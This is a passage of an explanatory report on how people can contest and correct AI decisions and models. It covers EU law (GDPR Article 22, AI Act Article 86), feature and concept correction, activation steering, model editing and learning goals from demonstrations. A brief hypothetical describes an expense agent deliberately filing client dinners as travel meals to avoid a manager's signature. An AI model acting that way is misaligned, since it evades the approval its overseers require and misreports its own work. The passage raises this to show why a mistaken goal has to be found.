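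The same court explained the right to information in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that a company that runs such a check must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how the result would have changed with different data may be appropriate, but handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

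The ruling is most useful for finding wrong entries, because the customer learns which data the company used. Her right to express her view lets her submit evidence the model never used, though the company doesn't have to accept it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people may also have a right to know how far equally good models disagree. They rely partly on the GDPR's Recital 71, which calls on companies to minimise the risk of errors. This seems a stretch, since using sound statistical methods is different from telling each applicant what other models would have decided.

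The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March, the Council's compromise text appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The wider package was still under negotiation in late May, when the presidency circulated another draft of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

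Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 doesn't, because it includes decisions people make based on an AI system's output. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But the article doesn't give people a right to have a decision reversed, and a lender might satisfy it by giving its main reasons without showing Omar the false default.

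The Act's timetable further weakens Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* confirms that the article still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the National Law Review gives the new date for credit assessment as 2 December 2027. It is therefore unclear how much anyone can use Article 86 before then. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use by the new date unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps an old system without significant design changes may never owe Omar an explanation under Article 86.

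Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* describes the aim of Article 14 as a system that responds to its human operator and can't override its built-in constraints. The article gives powers to the people assigned to oversee the system, so Omar would benefit only if one of them acted for him.

### Harm from someone else's agent

Suppose a company's AI agent rejects an invoice from Lena, a freelancer, after mistaking it for a duplicate. She can't see the agent's records or edit its work. If no person was involved in the decision and the loss is serious enough, Article 22 of the GDPR may let her contest the decision, and Article 15 may help her discover the mistake. If a clerk genuinely reviewed the agent's recommendation, Article 22 probably won't apply. Article 86 of the EU AI Act won't apply either, because paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

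Agents can also harm people without making a decision about them. The company's agent might delete a file that Lena shared or send her client a false statement about her work. Rights to have a decision explained or reversed don't apply well to such cases.

Lena has even less to rely on if the agent belongs to a private person. The AI Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in *Article 86*, excludes personal, non-professional use. If a neighbour's personal agent wrongly reports Lena to her landlord, the neighbour owes her no explanation under that article. The GDPR has a similar exemption for purely personal or household activity. Lena may have to wait until the landlord acts on the report and then contest the landlord's decision.

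She could complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. Under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act can do this. But an agent's mistake isn't necessarily an infringement, and the authority takes complaints into account when supervising the market, which may not get Lena's invoice paid.

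In practice, Lena depends on the company that runs the agent. It could show her the data the agent used, let her submit a delivery note, and run the agent on her invoice ten more times without letting it send or pay anything. If the agent approves the invoice in seven of those runs, the rejection was largely a matter of chance, as when equally good models give different results for Omar. The company would also need an employee with the authority to pay her and a way to undo whatever else the agent did after rejecting the invoice.

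## Correcting a model through its features, concepts and internal states

Even if the company pays Lena's invoice, its agent may reject her next one for the same reason unless someone corrects the agent. Some systems provide explanations that show what influenced an output and let people correct the system by editing those influences.

### Adjusting the words a classifier uses

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, call this approach explanatory debugging. Their example is Alice, an engineer who wants her email program to put her colleague Bob's hockey messages in a sports folder and his work messages in a project folder. If she only moves one hockey message to the sports folder, the program may start putting everything from Bob there. She needs a way to tell it to sort by topic rather than sender.

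Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorts messages into two folders with naive Bayes, a method that combines the size of each folder with the probability of each word appearing there. Users see a bar for every word the program uses. They can add or delete words, and drag a bar up to make a word count for more. The probability of word w in folder c is:

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is how often the word appears in messages already in the folder, and p is a starting count, normally 1, that stops the probability from being zero. The sums cover all the words the program uses. Dragging a bar up raises p, as if the word had appeared more often.

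Suppose the program uses ten words, which appear 30 times in total in each folder. "Stanley", as in hockey's Stanley Cup, appears twice in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is 3/40 = 7.5% for hockey and 1/40 = 2.5% for baseball, so seeing it triples the odds that a message is about hockey. If a user raises the word's p for hockey from 1 to 5, its probability for hockey becomes 7/44 = 15.9%, and seeing it multiplies the odds by 6.4.

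Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Forty used the full version, and 37 used one that let them label messages but showed no explanations. The program started with five labelled messages in each folder and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. The study measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both wrong predictions and missed messages.

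| Average result | With explanations | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 at the end | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34 points | 0.16 points |
| F1 if the program used every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of how the program works (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

(The gains per action are in hundredths of F1.)

People with explanations did better with far fewer labels. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers retrained each participant's classifier on every word in the messages that person had labelled, because the group without explanations had labelled almost four times as many. Explanatory debugging is therefore most useful when examples are scarce. Dana has perhaps two client dinners a month, so she can't give her expense agent 182 labelled examples.

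The users didn't need to understand everything. Those who saw explanations learned which words mattered but averaged 1.8 out of 8 on questions about the effect of folder size. Across all participants, understanding was only weakly correlated (0.28) with how accurate their classifiers became.

EluciDebug also marked every message whose predicted folder had just changed, so people could see whether a correction had worked. They could undo as many changes as they liked, since users can make a classifier worse. The system also adjusted p as new labels arrived, because otherwise a user's correction would have counted for less and less as the folders filled up.

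Dana can now type a sentence to a language model instead of dragging a bar, which is easier and lets her express more complicated rules. But unlike with EluciDebug, her correction has no fixed weight in the calculation, and she doesn't immediately see which of her other claims it would change.

### Marking reasons as irrelevant

A neural network may use thousands of inputs in combination, so it has no short list of words to adjust. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a way for people to correct such a model by marking inputs it shouldn't rely on. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the paper describes a model that learned the opposite because the asthma patients in its data had received better care.

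Training normally adjusts a model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Ross and colleagues add a penalty for relying on the marked inputs:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- **Right answers:** The first term is large when the model gives a low probability ŷ to the correct class k for example n.
- **Right reasons:** A is 1 where a person marked input d as irrelevant for example n, and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how much the model's output would shift if that input changed slightly. Halving this sensitivity cuts the penalty to a quarter.
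- **Small weights:** The third term is a standard penalty that keeps the model's weights θ small.

The settings λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the two penalties count.

One test used images of handwritten digits with a grey square in a corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test. The same network trained on normal digits reached 96%. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%.

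Someone has to do the marking, which was easy here because the researchers had added the squares themselves. In another experiment, with tiny coloured images, switching the network from one rule to another took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data. Fifty were enough if every round of training included some of them. Marking is harder when individual inputs, such as single pixels, mean nothing to people.

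It is also hard to tell from ordinary accuracy figures whether the correction worked. Developers usually choose a setting like λ₁ by checking accuracy on data held back from training, but that data often contains the same misleading shortcut, so a model that still uses the shortcut will score well. Ross and colleagues suggest choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms are about equal in size.

The penalty can make a model ignore asthma, but it can't make it treat asthma as a danger. It also covers only small changes in the marked input. If a lender marks postcodes as irrelevant, its model might still respond to a large change of postcode, or use the applicant's bank branch as a substitute. The penalty would be low in both cases, so the lender should also test whether changing applicants' postcodes and branches changes the decisions.

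### Correcting a concept

People often find concepts easier to judge than pixels. Orgad and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models as having an intermediate stage of human-defined concepts. The model first estimates whether each concept is present, then bases its prediction on those estimates. Someone who sees a wrong estimate can replace it, and the prediction updates without retraining.

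Suppose Dana's expense agent used such a model with three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1. The final stage computes:

score = 3 × (client present) + 1 × (several diners) − 1 × (during a trip) − 1.5

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns the score into the probability that the meal is client entertainment. For Dana's dinner, the model estimates 0.1 for a client, 0.9 for several diners and 1 for a trip. The score is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 − 1.5 = −1.3, which gives a probability of 21%, so the agent files it as a travel meal. Dana sees that the client estimate is wrong and changes it to 1. This raises the score to 1.4 and the probability to 80%, so the agent refiles the dinner as client entertainment.

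The concepts also help Dana find the cause of a wrong category. If every estimate had been right and the category still wrong, the error would have been in the final formula. She couldn't have fixed that by editing a concept, but she could have told the developer where to look.

The model will underestimate the next client too unless the developer uses Dana's corrections to retrain the first stage. The method also depends on the developer choosing the right concepts. If the correct category depends on whether business was the main purpose of the evening, and no concept covers that, Dana has nothing to correct. Developers have to collect examples labelled with each concept, and an agent that handles many kinds of task would need a very long list of concepts.

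### Faults that nobody suspected

These methods all depend on someone noticing that a word, input or concept is wrong. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people notice spurious cues, which predict the answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. A hospital's tag on an X-ray is one example.

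The researchers trained image models to rely on one of three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to an image switched its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. For a sound model, the figure had to be below 10%. They then compared the two kinds of model using three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attributions highlight the parts of an image that influenced the prediction.
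- Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names.
- Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the prediction.

When the researchers knew the cue and looked for it, feature attributions and concept activation could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. Feature attributions also sometimes made a sound model appear to rely on a cue. To simulate not knowing the cue, the researchers compared explanations only for images that didn't contain it. On those images, none of the methods could reliably distinguish faulty models from sound ones.

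They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. No explanation helped the participants who didn't know about the possible cues. Among those who did, the researchers found evidence that only concept activation helped, and only when the cues were visible.

This is a serious problem for correction, because an engineer who has never thought about hospital tags won't ask whether the model depends on them. It may not apply to every kind of explanation, though. EluciDebug listed every word its classifier used, so people could spot a strange one without suspecting it beforehand. On average, they deleted 7.4 of the classifier's ten original words. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations of neural networks may also reveal unknown cues, and proposes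 a common way to measure this across explanation types. But a measurable difference between two explanations is useful only if the person reading them can see it.

Ross and colleagues train a model, mark whatever it relied on most as irrelevant, and train another, so nobody has to suspect a cue beforehand. After several rounds, an expert picks the model with the most sensible reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second model reached normal accuracy although nobody had marked the squares by hand. Some later models went back to using the squares, so the expert's choice still matters, but comparing two models' reasons may be easier than noticing what is missing from one model's.

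### Steering a language model

Researchers try to find the parts of a language model that produce a behaviour and change them, because the model has no built-in list of words or concepts to edit. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises more than 200 papers around this sequence. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds its results to a running set of numbers called the residual stream. The numbers it computes as it runs are called activations. Steering changes the activations during a run, while editing changes the model's stored weights.

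The simplest way to steer is to add a fixed vector, or list of numbers:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the activation, w is a direction associated with some concept, and α is the strength. One way to find w is to average the activations for texts that contain the concept, average them for texts that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, and the averages were (3, 1) and (0, −3). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). With a strength of 10, steering changes an activation of (2, 1) to (8, 9).

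Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break activations into many features. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Researchers usually have a language model label the features afterwards.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples), using 500 concepts and two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the steering test, the model had to work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0.

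The paper also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
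| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

The difference between averages was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the weaker ones for steering. A developer might therefore be able to use a direction to tell reliably when an agent is processing a client dinner, but not to change how the agent files the claim. Stronger steering also made answers less relevant to the request, whichever method supplied the direction.

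### What changed in 2026

Later work has improved steering considerably. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underestimated sparse autoencoders because many of the features had poor labels. They labelled features by matching them to the tags users put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels and a steering strength chosen for each feature, sparse autoencoders came close to the LoRA score Wu and colleagues had reported. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because they were simpler, and remained ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen consider steering with these features a form of "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than for products.

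Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, went further and beat prompting on the benchmark. They compared a model's activations with and without an instruction in the prompt, and found that the instruction changed activations strongly at some words and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Theirs adjusts the amount to the activation at each word:

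h′ = h + α · λ(h) · z, where λ(h) = max(0, h·w + b)

Training adjusts w, b and the direction z so that the steered activations resemble those the instruction would have produced. The best version, which steers at every layer, scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.731 for prompting. On the larger model, it scored 1.120, compared with 1.075 for prompting. On the smaller model, the steered answers were noticeably less relevant to the request than the prompted ones, so the higher score came from including the concept more strongly.

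On a test of following formatting instructions, prompting the larger Gemma model succeeded 85.7% of the time, the best steering method 71.9%, and the two together 93.1%. Adding steering to a prompt improved accuracy on all four models tested, though it made some of them less coherent. But the steering method learns by imitating prompts that work, so the developer can't use it if nobody can find an instruction that makes Dana's agent file client dinners correctly.

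Steering can also introduce a spurious cue. If most of a developer's examples of client dinners come from Paris, the direction for "client dinner" will partly be a direction for Paris. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by taking about 90% of the examples for ten *AxBench* concepts from one group of topics. A direction based on averages then scored 46% lower. Their method removes the parts of a direction along which examples of other concepts vary more than examples of the target, and its score fell by only 12%.

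Prompting still beat this method on *AxBench*, for example by 0.97 to 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B. A language model judged the *AxBench* results, and 23 human raters ranked the methods in the same order. On truthfulness, the method scored 80.3 out of 100 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 58.7 for a prompt. It also did better than prompting on personality traits for all three models tested. The prompts in these comparisons were short instructions, so more careful wording might have narrowed the gap.

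Scores also depend on how well researchers tune the methods they compare against. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on *AxBench* concepts with Gemma-2-2B, far above the roughly 0.64 that Wu and colleagues had reported for that model. A lighter method called a shift adapter scored 0.867. The two papers used different set-ups, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but such a large gap is a reason not to treat any one ranking as settled.

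Prompting therefore no longer generally beats steering, but it is still sensible to try prompting first, since it takes only a sentence. These benchmarks also mostly measure whether a method can add a topic, trait or format to an answer. Dana has a different task: she needs the agent to stop applying a bad rule to one kind of receipt without changing anything else it does. Steering might have one advantage for her. As Heyman and Vandeputte note, other text in a prompt can override an instruction, and researchers hope that steering will be harder to override. This could matter for an expense agent, which reads receipts that strangers wrote.

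### Finding a fact and editing it

Editing changes the model permanently, so it might seem to suit Dana better. A natural approach is to find where the model stores the faulty information and edit that place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, an early open language model with six billion parameters.

They located facts with causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model in their example assigned Seattle a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the subject's name cut this to 0.1%. The researchers then copied activations from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the probability returned:

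tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

If copying one group of layers raised the probability to 47%, the effect would be 0.469/0.922, or 51%. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

Next they used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. Edits at layer 6, the usual choice, averaged 99%. But facts that causal tracing located more strongly at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there (a correlation of −0.13), and tracing results were almost unrelated to edit success at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

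The edits averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation must therefore come from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left causal tracing little to predict. This helps explain the result, but it doesn't justify the assumption behind locating facts before editing them. Results were similar with other editing methods, models and measures of success. When the researchers designed a version of the task to match causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing had some relation to editing success, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

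A successful edit is weak evidence that an explanation found the right place, because an edit somewhere else might have worked just as well. Barez proposed a design in which software locates the faulty part of a model before choosing how to edit it. The software should also try the same edit in other places and keep the one that works best.

The choice of which activations to steer seems to matter more for some kinds of steering than for others. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), steering carefully chosen activations gave Gemma-2-9B an average accuracy of 84.0% on commonsense and maths questions, while steering randomly chosen ones gave 79.1%. A simpler method, which chooses activations by how much they differ between contrasting examples, gave 83.1%, so the more elaborate search added less than a percentage point.

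Wherever developers edit a model, they have to check how far the change spreads. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit still worked when they rephrased the prompt, and whether it left similar facts unchanged. An edit about Paris should still apply if the question is worded differently, but it shouldn't change the model's answer about which country Marseille is in. Likewise, a correction to Dana's agent should cover lunch with a client but not breakfast at her hotel.

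### Who can make the change

Most of these methods are out of reach for the person who notices the mistake.

| Method | What it requires | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a prompt | A text box | The user |
| Adjusting words or concepts | A model and interface designed for it | The user, if the developer provides them |
| Marking inputs as irrelevant | Marked examples and retraining | An expert marks, the developer retrains |
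| Steering | Access to activations during a run | Whoever runs the model |
| Editing | Access to the weights | The developer, or anyone running an open-weight model |

Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need access to a model's weights and activations, but many of the most powerful models are proprietary. Even with access, people need specialised software and detailed knowledge of how models work. If Dana's finance team ran an open-weight model on its own servers, the team would be free to steer or edit the model but would probably have to hire someone who knew how.

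With a proprietary model, Dana and the finance team can reword instructions and report mistakes. Their reports would be more useful if the agent's explanations were specific enough to include. Orgad and colleagues similarly suggest that in medicine, engineers can learn how a model fails when a doctor complains about an unreliable explanation.

The developer could also do the technical work once and give users a simple control. For example, it could find a direction in the model's activations that makes the agent look harder for evidence of a client, test it on past claims, and offer it as a setting for business dinners. Dana could then turn the setting on without knowing anything about activations. She would need to be able to see which of her claims it changed, and turn it off if the agent started mistaking her hotel breakfasts for client meals.

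## Finding and correcting a mistaken goal

If Dana's agent knew that a client was at the table and chose travel meals to avoid needing a manager's signature, a setting that makes it look harder for evidence of a client won't help. To correct the agent, Dana has to find out what goal it is pursuing. Researchers have studied this problem most precisely in robots, because a robot's goal can sometimes be written as a short formula.

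### Learning a goal from demonstrations

A reward function gives a score to each situation a system can be in, and the system tries to get the highest total. The simplest kind adds up weighted features:

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

Here s is the situation, each φ is a feature (such as the distance between a robot's hand and a laptop), and each θ is that feature's weight. The reward for a whole path is the sum of the rewards for the situations along it.

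People find it hard to choose the right weights, so inverse reinforcement learning estimates them from behaviour. A person demonstrates the task several times, and the program finds weights that would make those demonstrations good choices.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and her paths pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot then keeps the cup upright but moves too close to the laptop. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have been too busy with the cup. This is an identifiability problem, meaning different goals fit the same data equally well.

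Their model of a demonstrator shows why. The probability that she chooses a path is proportional to:

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Each φ is now the feature's total along the path, and each β measures how consistently she attends to that feature. Suppose two paths are equally good for the cup, but the laptop feature is 0.8 on one and 0.2 on the other, where higher means farther away. The odds that she takes the safer path are exp(0.6βθ) to 1. If she cares about the laptop (θ = 1) and attends to it (β = 5), the odds are about 20 to 1. The odds are even if she doesn't care (θ = 0), or if she cares but isn't attending (β = 0). More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish these two cases, and standard methods assume she doesn't care.

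### Asking about a neglected feature

Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, searches for features the person may have neglected and prompts the person for new demonstrations that focus on them. In an example with invented numbers, the cup tilts by 4, 6, 5, 3 and 7 degrees in five demonstrations, and the robot's hand passes 10, 45, 25, 60 and 35 cm from the laptop.

The method first calculates the variance of each feature, which is 2.5 for tilt and 362.5 for distance. People tend to hold a feature steady when they attend to it, so a large variance suggests they neglected it.

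These two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is based on degrees and the other on centimetres. The researchers therefore simulate demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore others, and record how much each feature varies in both cases. Suppose the simulations give the observed tilt variance a likelihood of 0.9 if she attended to tilt and 0.1 if she didn't. For the distance variance, the figures are 0.1 and 0.6. The method then uses Bayes' rule to compare every possible set of neglected features. If all four sets were equally likely beforehand, the results are:

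| Neglected | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 13% |
| Tilt only | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 1% |
| Distance only | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 77% |
| Both | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 9% |

The robot picks the most probable set and puts it into a fixed sentence: "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." It then asks her to demonstrate the task again with that in mind. Suppose she gives three more demonstrations and passes the laptop at 55, 60 and 65 cm, but lets the cup tilt more than before because she is watching the laptop.

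Finally, the method relearns the weights θ from all eight demonstrations. It counts the first five as strong evidence about tilt and weak evidence about distance, and the last three the other way round. The method fits θ rather than averaging distances, but a weighted average roughly shows the effect. The plain average of the eight distances is 44 cm. If the first five count a tenth as much as the others, the average is 56 cm, much closer to what she does when she is paying attention. The same weighting keeps the method from treating her careless tilting in the new demonstrations as a change of mind about the cup.

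In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, the method generally recovered the intended reward faster than asking about random features did. It helped little when the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table. Paths that did well on the other features often did well on height too, so neglecting height did not necessarily teach the robot to behave badly.

### How much the explanation helped

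Merker and colleagues also tested the explanations on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. Each person taught it under three conditions: the robot asked for demonstrations without giving guidance, first carried out the path it rated best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The neglected feature was distance from a person in one task and distance from a laptop in the other. The researchers combined each person's new demonstrations with a fixed initial set, relearned the reward, and measured the change in quality of the paths it favoured, as a share of the range of rewards across all the test paths.

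| Before demonstrating, participants | Mean change in normalised reward | Participants who preferred this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Got no guidance | −0.018 | 2 |
| Watched the robot's path | −0.016 | 5 |
| Heard the explanation | +0.021 | 5 |

Only the explanation led to an improvement on average, and its advantage over the other two conditions was statistically significant but small, at about 4% of the range. The explanation didn't significantly reduce the participants' workload.

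The comparison in the table also combines the effect of the explanation with that of the weighting, because the researchers weighted the demonstrations only in the explanation condition. When they removed the weighting, the result with the explanation fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as with no explanation. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the result was still slightly better with the explanation, but the differences were no longer significant. So the explanation alone did not lead people to give demonstrations that an ordinary learning method could learn more from. With 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

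Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot can't know what the person was attending to. That is true of the new demonstrations, but the robot has already worked out which feature the person probably neglected in the first ones, so it could discount those on that feature without saying anything. On this reading, the explanation is useful partly because it helps the robot interpret what the person does next.

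Nearly everyone given the explanation reported emphasising the feature it named, while those who had watched the robot often picked the wrong one. The explanation also made people's demonstrations less consistent on the features it didn't name. But on average they kept the robot hardly any farther from the laptop than people in the other conditions did, because some took the request to mean a safe working distance and others took it to mean as far away as possible. The robot had named a feature without saying what it currently did about it. "I plan to pass 10 cm from the laptop. Is that too close?" would have been easier to answer.

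The study didn't test two important cases. The explanation always named the right feature, but a deployed robot might name the wrong one. If it named tilt, the method would discount the careful demonstrations of tilt and trust the careless ones of distance, which could make the learned goal worse. The participants also knew from the start that all four objectives mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop. The study therefore doesn't show that the method can tell indifference from neglect, which was the original problem.

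The method leaves much of that problem to a language model, which removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. This saves people from questions about forks and apples, but someone with an unusual concern will never be asked about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters and then collect demonstrations. For many features, the answer might be enough without demonstrations.

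### Showing people what a system has learned

Besides naming a gap, one way to explain a goal is to show people the reward function the system has learned. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) give a good reason to look at the reward as well as the behaviour. Bad behaviour often doesn't reveal whether the system learned the wrong reward (a goal error) or is pursuing the right one badly (an execution error). They also expect goals to stay simpler than the behaviour that serves them, much as a passenger may know a driver is heading for the airport without being able to predict the turns.

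Sanneman and Shah (2021) argue in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that people will teach a system more efficiently if explanations show them the gaps in its understanding of their goal. They distinguish explanations that describe the reward's features from those that show the behaviour it leads to, and propose an experiment to compare them. Their later paper, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared a broad range of techniques. According to *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023), manually written summaries of the key features gave a good balance between understanding and workload, though helping people understand a system does not by itself help them correct it.

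In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent playing a simple strategy game. One explanation highlighted what the agent was attending to, and another used bars to show what kinds of reward it expected. Only the two together significantly improved understanding.

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, adapt counterfactual explanations to reward functions. The user sees part of a path the agent took, an alternative from the same starting point, and the reward for each. In their example, a car that drives straight gets +4, and one that swerves gets +2. A user might conclude that the reward function penalises swerving or that it penalises getting close to the next lane, and would need several pairs to tell which.

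Wehner and colleagues' program searches for informative pairs of an original path and an alternative, using six criteria that include a large difference in reward and closeness between the two paths. They tested the pairs on a neural network standing in for a person. After training on 800 pairs from a simulated burning building, the network's predictions of the reward on new paths had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true values. The pairs therefore carry information about the reward but leave much of it unexplained. The network also learned from 46 prepared features of each path, which a person wouldn't have. The researchers hope that users will eventually correct rewards with new demonstrations or feedback, but they didn't test this.

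An explanation can also reveal a mistake that makes no difference to behaviour. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model for a small grid in which an agent should get 1 point for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. A map of the pixels that influenced the score suggested that the model had learned something else, so they tested it on handmade inputs. When they removed the goal, the score was close to 1, even though the agent hadn't reached it. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two, the score was close to 0. The model had learned to give a point whenever no goal was visible, which normally happens only when the agent is standing on the goal.

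Agents trained on this faulty reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the correct one, even on grids with two goals. But if the grid contained an object that destroyed every goal, the faulty reward would encourage an agent to head for that object. An overseer who finds such a mistake therefore has to identify and test the situations where it would matter before deciding how urgently to fix it.

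### Choosing between rewards

Reward designers have an intervention that most users lack, because they can replace the reward function. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, built a measure to help them choose. A person ranks examples of behaviour, and the measure compares this ranking with the one the reward implies. Without ties, it is:

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

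The score measures how closely a reward function's ranking of outcomes matches a person's, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In one example, a reward function gives a car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of crashing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while a sensible person would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

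The disagreement points to a specific correction. The risky trip ranks below staying parked once the penalty for a crash exceeds 90, so a penalty of 100 would fix the ranking. The designer couldn't work this out from the score alone, because a reward whose only mistake was preferring staying parked to a safe trip would also score 0.67. That mistake is much less dangerous, since a car that stays parked won't take a trip with a 10% risk of crashing.

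Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn reward. Participants repeatedly chose between two reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water. They picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% when they also saw the score, and 95% when they saw both the score and a chart of the two rankings. The score also reduced their workload from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. Most participants liked the version with the chart best, and one explained that it showed exactly which behaviours were out of order.

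This is better evidence of correction than a test of understanding would be, since participants had to make a decision and the researchers checked its results. But participants only chose between two ready-made functions. The ranking of 12 examples also came from the same measure of success that the researchers used to judge the agents, so it contained no human mistakes. An expert would need time to produce a ranking and might get it wrong. Designers who adjust a reward until it scores well on those 12 examples could also miss a fault elsewhere.

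### When a request fits several goals

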